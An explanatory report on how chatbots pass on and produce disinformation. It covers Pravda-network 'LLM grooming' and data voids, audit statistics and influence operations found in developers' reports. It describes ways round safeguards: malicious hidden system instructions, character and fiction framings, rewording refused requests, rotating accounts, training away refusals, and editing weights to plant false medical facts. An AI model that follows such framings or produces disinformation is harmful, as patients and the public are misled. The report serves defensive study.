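Researchers call a subject with little reliable coverage a *data void*. Voting among retrieved pages can't help there, because none of them gives the true answer. The best-known dispute about data voids concerns the Pravda network.

The network's roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of answers. Some researchers believe the network's real target is chatbots, and call this tactic *LLM grooming*. Their view is plausible partly because few people seem to read the sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them.

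In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much lower rates. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

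The choice of question made a large difference to the citations:

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers that cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Narrow claims that matched Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Some of the narrow questions were about details of biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found little else. They criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, for not publishing its full list of questions or its coding rules, and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

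The choice of questions doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if all 21 answers that supported a false claim came from NewsGuard's five questions, the rate on those questions would be 13%, far below 33%. The remaining difference may come from the other stories in NewsGuard's test, its wider range of chatbots or its method of counting. The chatbots may also have changed between March and late April. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time when the audit was repeated in May, but this figure includes cases where a chatbot declined to answer.

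Three of the four chatbots in the Harvard study gave nearly the same answers each time, so its 416 answers are closer to 52 separate tests (13 questions for each chatbot) than to 416. All the questions were in English.

Another problem is that grooming and data voids are compatible explanations. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to produce Pravda citations across all types of question. But a propaganda network has the best chance of influencing answers on subjects that nobody else covers, so a competent campaign might also produce citations only on narrow questions. The researchers acknowledge that someone can create a data void artificially. An article in Lawfare describes how a false story can exploit a data void by spreading through fringe sites until chatbots that summarize the web reinforce it. The article treats this as an unintended effect, separate from the deliberate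 tactic of LLM grooming, but citations alone may not show which occurred.

Their evidence weighs against the stronger claim that the network has changed chatbots' answers on well-covered subjects. The citations show only that the chatbots found Pravda pages through search, not that the network's articles had altered the models through training.

How chatbots handled these pages may matter more to developers than the dispute over motive. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting a false claim, about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. A system that detects conflicting reports and gives them equal weight can make a fabricated story look like a genuine controversy.

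### The newest audits

NewsGuard regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. The table shows three of its audits. Some values in the final column are calculated from the other figures.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The title of NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) is correct for August 2024 to August 2025, but the July figure shows how much the rate can change in a month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that the share of answers that either repeated a false claim or gave no answer fell from 40% in June to 25% in July. Each audit uses only a few claims, so a single false claim that most of the chatbots repeat can change the average substantially.

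Chatbots also differed widely in how often they repeated false claims. In August 2025, Claude did so in 10% of answers, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT in 40% and Inflection's chatbot in 57%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which used ten false claims, reported that 11 chatbots repeated more than 28% of them on average in January 2026.

NewsGuard's experiment with NPR is more recent and has a more openly described method. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard asked the six most widely used US chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half were worded as if the story were true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion, so partly correct answers counted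 as failures.

The chatbots challenged false stories more often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results challenged them less often. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, but Bing's failed to challenge most of them. Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures still gave useful context, and that people rarely ask such questions.

Audits built from known falsehoods are weak evidence about everyday use. The British charity Full Fact asked chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, including some on voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that no model repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But the models sometimes presented outdated rules as current, an error that a search for copied or malicious pages wouldn't catch.

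NPR's experiment also includes one of the clearest 2026 examples of a planted story reaching a chatbot's answer. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such story, but pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated it. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. The case shows that planted content can change a chatbot's answer, although the people behind the video may have been trying to mislead human viewers rather than chatbots.

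### How web search can help and harm at once

Search supplies facts that a model would otherwise guess, so it can reduce hallucinations on well-covered subjects. But it can also supply falsehoods when a false story circulates widely. A model without search might have no information about the story and would either decline to answer or guess.

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 questions, 50 of them about false stories online. Without search, it answers 190 of the 950 ordinary questions falsely, repeats five of the false stories and declines to discuss 30. With search, it answers only 60 ordinary questions falsely, but it repeats 15 of the false stories and declines to discuss none. Total false answers fall from 195 to 75 while repeated misinformation triples, so an accurate report of either result alone could mislead.

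NewsGuard's audits fit this account. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the chatbots repeated more false claims but also debunked more, because they stopped declining to answer. As a share of attempted answers, repeated falsehoods rose from 26% (18/69) to 35%, a smaller increase than in the headline figures. During that year, developers gave chatbots web access and also trained or set them to answer more questions, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The audits can't separate the effects of these two changes. A tester could do so by asking the same questions with search on and off, and with and without permission to decline.

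Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once the articles are in its training data. However, Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it wrote about them.

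Sometimes a false claim has been corrected only in another language. Caulfield saw a chatbot use a Turkish article with the only rebuttal of a conspiracy theory. A system that searches only in the user's language would have found a data void.

A developer could combine these defences as follows:

1. Extract the factual claims in the user's question and search for them in neutral wording, in more than one language if local coverage is thin.
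2. Record the publisher of each page and treat copies as one source.
3. Answer from each source separately and compare the results.
4. If reliable sources contradict a claim, correct it in the first sentence. Don't present a known propaganda site as one side of a debate.
5. If only one source supports an answer, or none of the sources is reliable, put that at the top too, or abstain.
6. Check that the pages support each claim in the finished answer. NPR cites a study in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources.

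The test set should include questions for which none, one, three or all of the retrieved pages are false, and the developer should report errors and abstentions separately for each group. It should also include true stories that only one outlet has covered. A system that abstains on all of these stories will look safe in an audit of false claims but be of little use to someone who asks about local matters such as a small town's water supply.

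## Preventing users from generating disinformation

Checking sources helps users who want the truth, but some users want a model to write something false, such as an article that blames vaccines for autism. A model may write one even if it would reject the claim when asked directly. The cause isn't missing information or uncertainty, so better training data, calibration training and abstention training don't prevent it.

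OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or politics without revealing who is behind them. Such an operation can deceive readers by publishing accurate articles under a false name, and a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the articles.

### Refusals, classifiers and account monitoring

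In *refusal training*, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing such requests. The model then decides whether to refuse based on the current conversation. It can't verify a user's stated purpose or see what the user asked for in other chats.

*Adversarial training* adds requests that the model previously failed to refuse to its training data, each paired with the response it should have given. This corrects known failures, but only testing with adaptive attacks can show how well the training covers new ones.

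*Classifiers* are separate models that screen text. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. The output classifier can block a false article even if the request looked harmless, but only if it detects that the content is false or harmful. It can't determine whether the user will publish the article as news or put it in a novel.

*Account-level monitoring* means looking for patterns across many conversations and comparing them with activity elsewhere, such as networks of fake social media accounts. It can uncover a campaign whose individual requests look harmless, though often only after some of the material has circulated.

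Many requests look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone", where translating a text or creating a website could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Operators described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also asked ChatGPT to extract usernames and format data for worksheets, tasks that contain no false claims for a classifier to detect.

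Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an influence operation, and a certain request is three times as likely to come from such an account as from an ordinary one. That request alone raises the probability that the account belongs to an influence operation to only about 3 in 100,000. Ten independent signs of the same strength multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which raises the probability to about 37%.

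However, the signs must be independent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Kenyan operator who used Claude to produce political posts in batches of exactly 50, and used the same method to advertise shops. Ten such batches are barely more suspicious than one, because an ordinary marketer might also order ten.

### Health chatbots with hidden instructions

Companies can build their own chatbots on a developer's model by giving it standing instructions that users don't see. *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when those instructions are malicious. The researchers told five models to answer health questions incorrectly in an authoritative, scientific tone, then asked each model ten questions twice.

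*It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) describes a test in which 88 of 100 chatbot answers were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Grok Beta each gave false answers all 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 of 20 times. The false answers claimed, for example, that HIV is airborne and that garlic can replace antibiotics. Some included fake citations to real medical journals.

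The difference between Claude and the other models is too large to be due to chance, but Claude's 40% rate is a rough estimate. If its 20 answers were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. The answers came from asking the same ten questions twice, which makes the estimate even less certain.

A patient who gets a false answer from a chatbot instructed to give one didn't ask for it and can't see the instructions, so advice to word questions carefully is useless. Modi and colleagues call for screening outputs, which seems feasible for familiar medical myths because a classifier can check the answer against established knowledge without inferring anyone's intentions.

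### Direct and indirect requests

Much of the same team later tested six consumer chatbots with their default safety settings. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) submitted 90 requests for disinformation to each chatbot in late November 2025. Of these, 30 were direct, 30 involved a character and 30 were framed as fiction. The table shows how many requests of each kind produced disinformation.

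| Chatbot and model | Direct | Character | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |

A test with only direct requests would have ranked Gemini equal to ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's safeguards apparently responded more to the wording of a request than to its substance.

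Copilot and ChatGPT both used OpenAI models but had very different results. The cause could be the change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 or the safeguards each company built around its chatbot. The study tested complete products, so it can't separate the effect of the model from that of the safeguards.

Safeguards can also get worse. In a similar test in 2023, Copilot had refused every direct request, while ChatGPT and Bard (now Gemini) had complied with some. Developers should therefore repeat such tests after every update.

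Even a system with a perfect score, with no failures in 90 independent attempts, could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. The requests came from the 2023 test and didn't change in response to refusals, so a persistent attacker might do better. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* used four consecutive rounds of attacks. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 produced nearly all the medical disinformation requested, and even the most resistant system, GPT-4o through Copilot, refused in only 15 of 50 cases.

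### Influence operations in developers' reports

Developers' own investigations show how safeguards work against people with time and money. Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts on X. Claude refused or partly refused several requests and identified one document as material for political defamation. The operator then reworded the requests in milder terms and kept building the platform. The refusals hindered the operator, but Anthropic stopped the activity by finding and removing the account.

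Monitoring can also miss operations spread across many accounts or several companies' models. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 false stories, which left fewer suspicious signs in each account. The operator also generated 1,500 descriptions of images, probably for use in other companies' models, so no single developer could see the whole operation. Developers can help each other by sharing information, as when a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation.

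In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors and less often to generate fake material. Those reports gave investigators a detailed account of the campaign. A filter for false content would have blocked little of this work, and an early refusal might have sent the operators to another tool before anyone learned what they were doing.

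The operation also ran a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local employees apparently worked in good faith and wrote much of its published material themselves.

AI seems to have mattered more to a separate Iranian operation. It used ChatGPT to polish articles by seven invented journalists and pitch them to editors, and about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of them. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher of influence operations, told NPR that a few years ago a similar operation would have struggled much more to write text that legitimate outlets would accept. But editing an opinion article is an ordinary request, and the journalists' identities were false regardless of whether the articles were accurate.

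These reports come from the companies whose safeguards are in question and cover only the operations those companies found, so they can't show what share goes undetected.

### When persuasion lowers accuracy

Users can also get false claims without asking for any. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, most of which tried to persuade them of a particular view. Participants rated their agreement with that view on a 100-point scale before and after the discussion, and the researchers fact-checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

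Telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. But it made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The table shows the effects of other changes, in percentage points.

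| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama models: choose the reply that a scoring model expects to persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models: fine-tune on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B: use invented information instead of facts and evidence | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

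The most persuasive combination of methods produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

A request for factual arguments in favor of a legitimate political position gives no grounds for refusal, and a rule against such requests would also stop campaigners and students preparing for a debate. An output classifier trained to recognize well-known myths would miss most errors in an argument about housing or taxes. To catch them, it would have to check each claim as it appeared.

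The false claims were probably a by-product of the effort to supply more information. Telling Llama to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. Across all conditions, the researchers also found no evidence that false claims added persuasive power once they controlled for the total number of claims. So these errors resemble hallucinations more than deliberate lies, and remedies for hallucination may help, such as retrieval or a reward that penalizes false claims. The third row of the table suggests that a developer could improve accuracy without making the model less persuasive, although fine-tuning on persuasive conversations is an unusual way to do it.

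A version of GPT-4o with web search judged the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The effects on opinion may be smaller outside a study, because participants were paid volunteers who talked to the model for nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to do this in ordinary life. Still, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), reports that AI can now outdo expert human persuaders.

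### Satire, fiction and research

Blocking false content can obstruct legitimate work. A novelist may need a speech for a fraudulent doctor, and a satirist may need an absurd news report. Researchers also need falsehoods. Alber and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write false medical articles for their data-poisoning experiment, and von Klinski and colleagues had models play flat-earthers to test lie detectors. Those detectors wouldn't distinguish disinformation from legitimate work, because a model that writes a liar's dialogue also contradicts what it would normally say.

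One compromise is to complete the request but make the falsehood obvious. In their test of six consumer chatbots, Modi and colleagues didn't count an answer as disinformation if it corrected the claim or included a clear disclaimer. This approach works for readers who see the whole answer, but a user can delete a disclaimer in seconds. Exempting all fiction from safeguards isn't safe either, since four of the six chatbots produced disinformation in response to at least 80% of the fictional requests.

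The form of the requested output may be a better guide than its topic to whether a model should refuse. A scene in which a character distrusts vaccines is hard to pass off as medical advice, while an article with invented references is ready to publish. All 90 requests in the consumer test were harmful, so a chatbot that refused every question about health would have got a perfect score. To check for this, a developer can write pairs of requests on the same subject, one legitimate and one harmful, and measure how often the model refuses each.

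### Models that anyone can modify

Anyone can download an open-weight model, train away its refusals and run it without classifiers or an account. Even small models may be good enough to produce disinformation. When Hackenburg and colleagues added their scoring method to Llama 3.1 8B, the model's effect on opinions rose from about 6 points to 9, matching or exceeding the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

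A modified model can also mislead people who trust it. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how changing just 1.1% of a model's weights can plant false biomedical facts without reducing its performance on other biomedical tasks. Ordinary tests may not reveal such a change, so hospitals should download medical models from sources they can verify.

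Safeguards on closed models still have some value. The Russian and Iranian operators used VPNs to reach ChatGPT even though OpenAI blocks access from Russia, which suggests that they found it more useful or convenient than the alternatives. A safeguard that pushes them to a weaker model therefore hinders them, though it will hinder them less if open models catch up.

### Less output, but less belief?

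Many operations produce plenty of material that few people see. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a network whose main X account had 172 followers in August 2025 and never got more than four retweets on a post. Its 50 YouTube videos together had about 255,000 views, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone reshared or cited them. If a lack of attention limits an operation, halving its output may make little difference.

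The Russian campaign in Latin America did spread, and OpenAI rated its impact 5, the second-highest level on the scale and the first such rating for an operation it had disrupted, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The volume of AI text contributed little to the campaign's success. The operators claimed to have tricked schools in Peru into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist, and a Polish news report about one event led a member of the European Parliament to respond.

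Ratings of this kind measure how far a story spreads, not how many people believe it, and a count of banned accounts measures neither. To tell whether a ban works, investigators would need to track whether the same claims kept circulating after it and whether the operators moved to another tool.

The objection is weaker for health chatbots, because a false answer about antibiotics can harm the patient who reads it even if nobody shares it.

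### Resistance to misuse and ordinary hallucination

None of the safeguard tests described here compared a model's hallucination rate before and after it was made more resistant to disinformation requests. There is little reason to expect a large reduction, since training a model to refuse to write an anti-vaccine article doesn't teach it facts it lacks, such as a little-known person's birthday.

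Results from two studies suggest that models can be similar at avoiding hallucination but differ in refusing to generate disinformation. In the news study by Suzgun and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected false details in questions about equally often. In the consumer test, however, Gemini produced disinformation for 58 of the 90 requests and Claude for none. This compares only two products, and detecting false premises is just one part of avoiding hallucination.

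A developer could test the link by comparing a model's errors and abstentions on factual questions before and after safeguard training. A system that checks every claim in the output is more likely to reduce both problems, because it can catch a falsehood whether or not the user asked for it.
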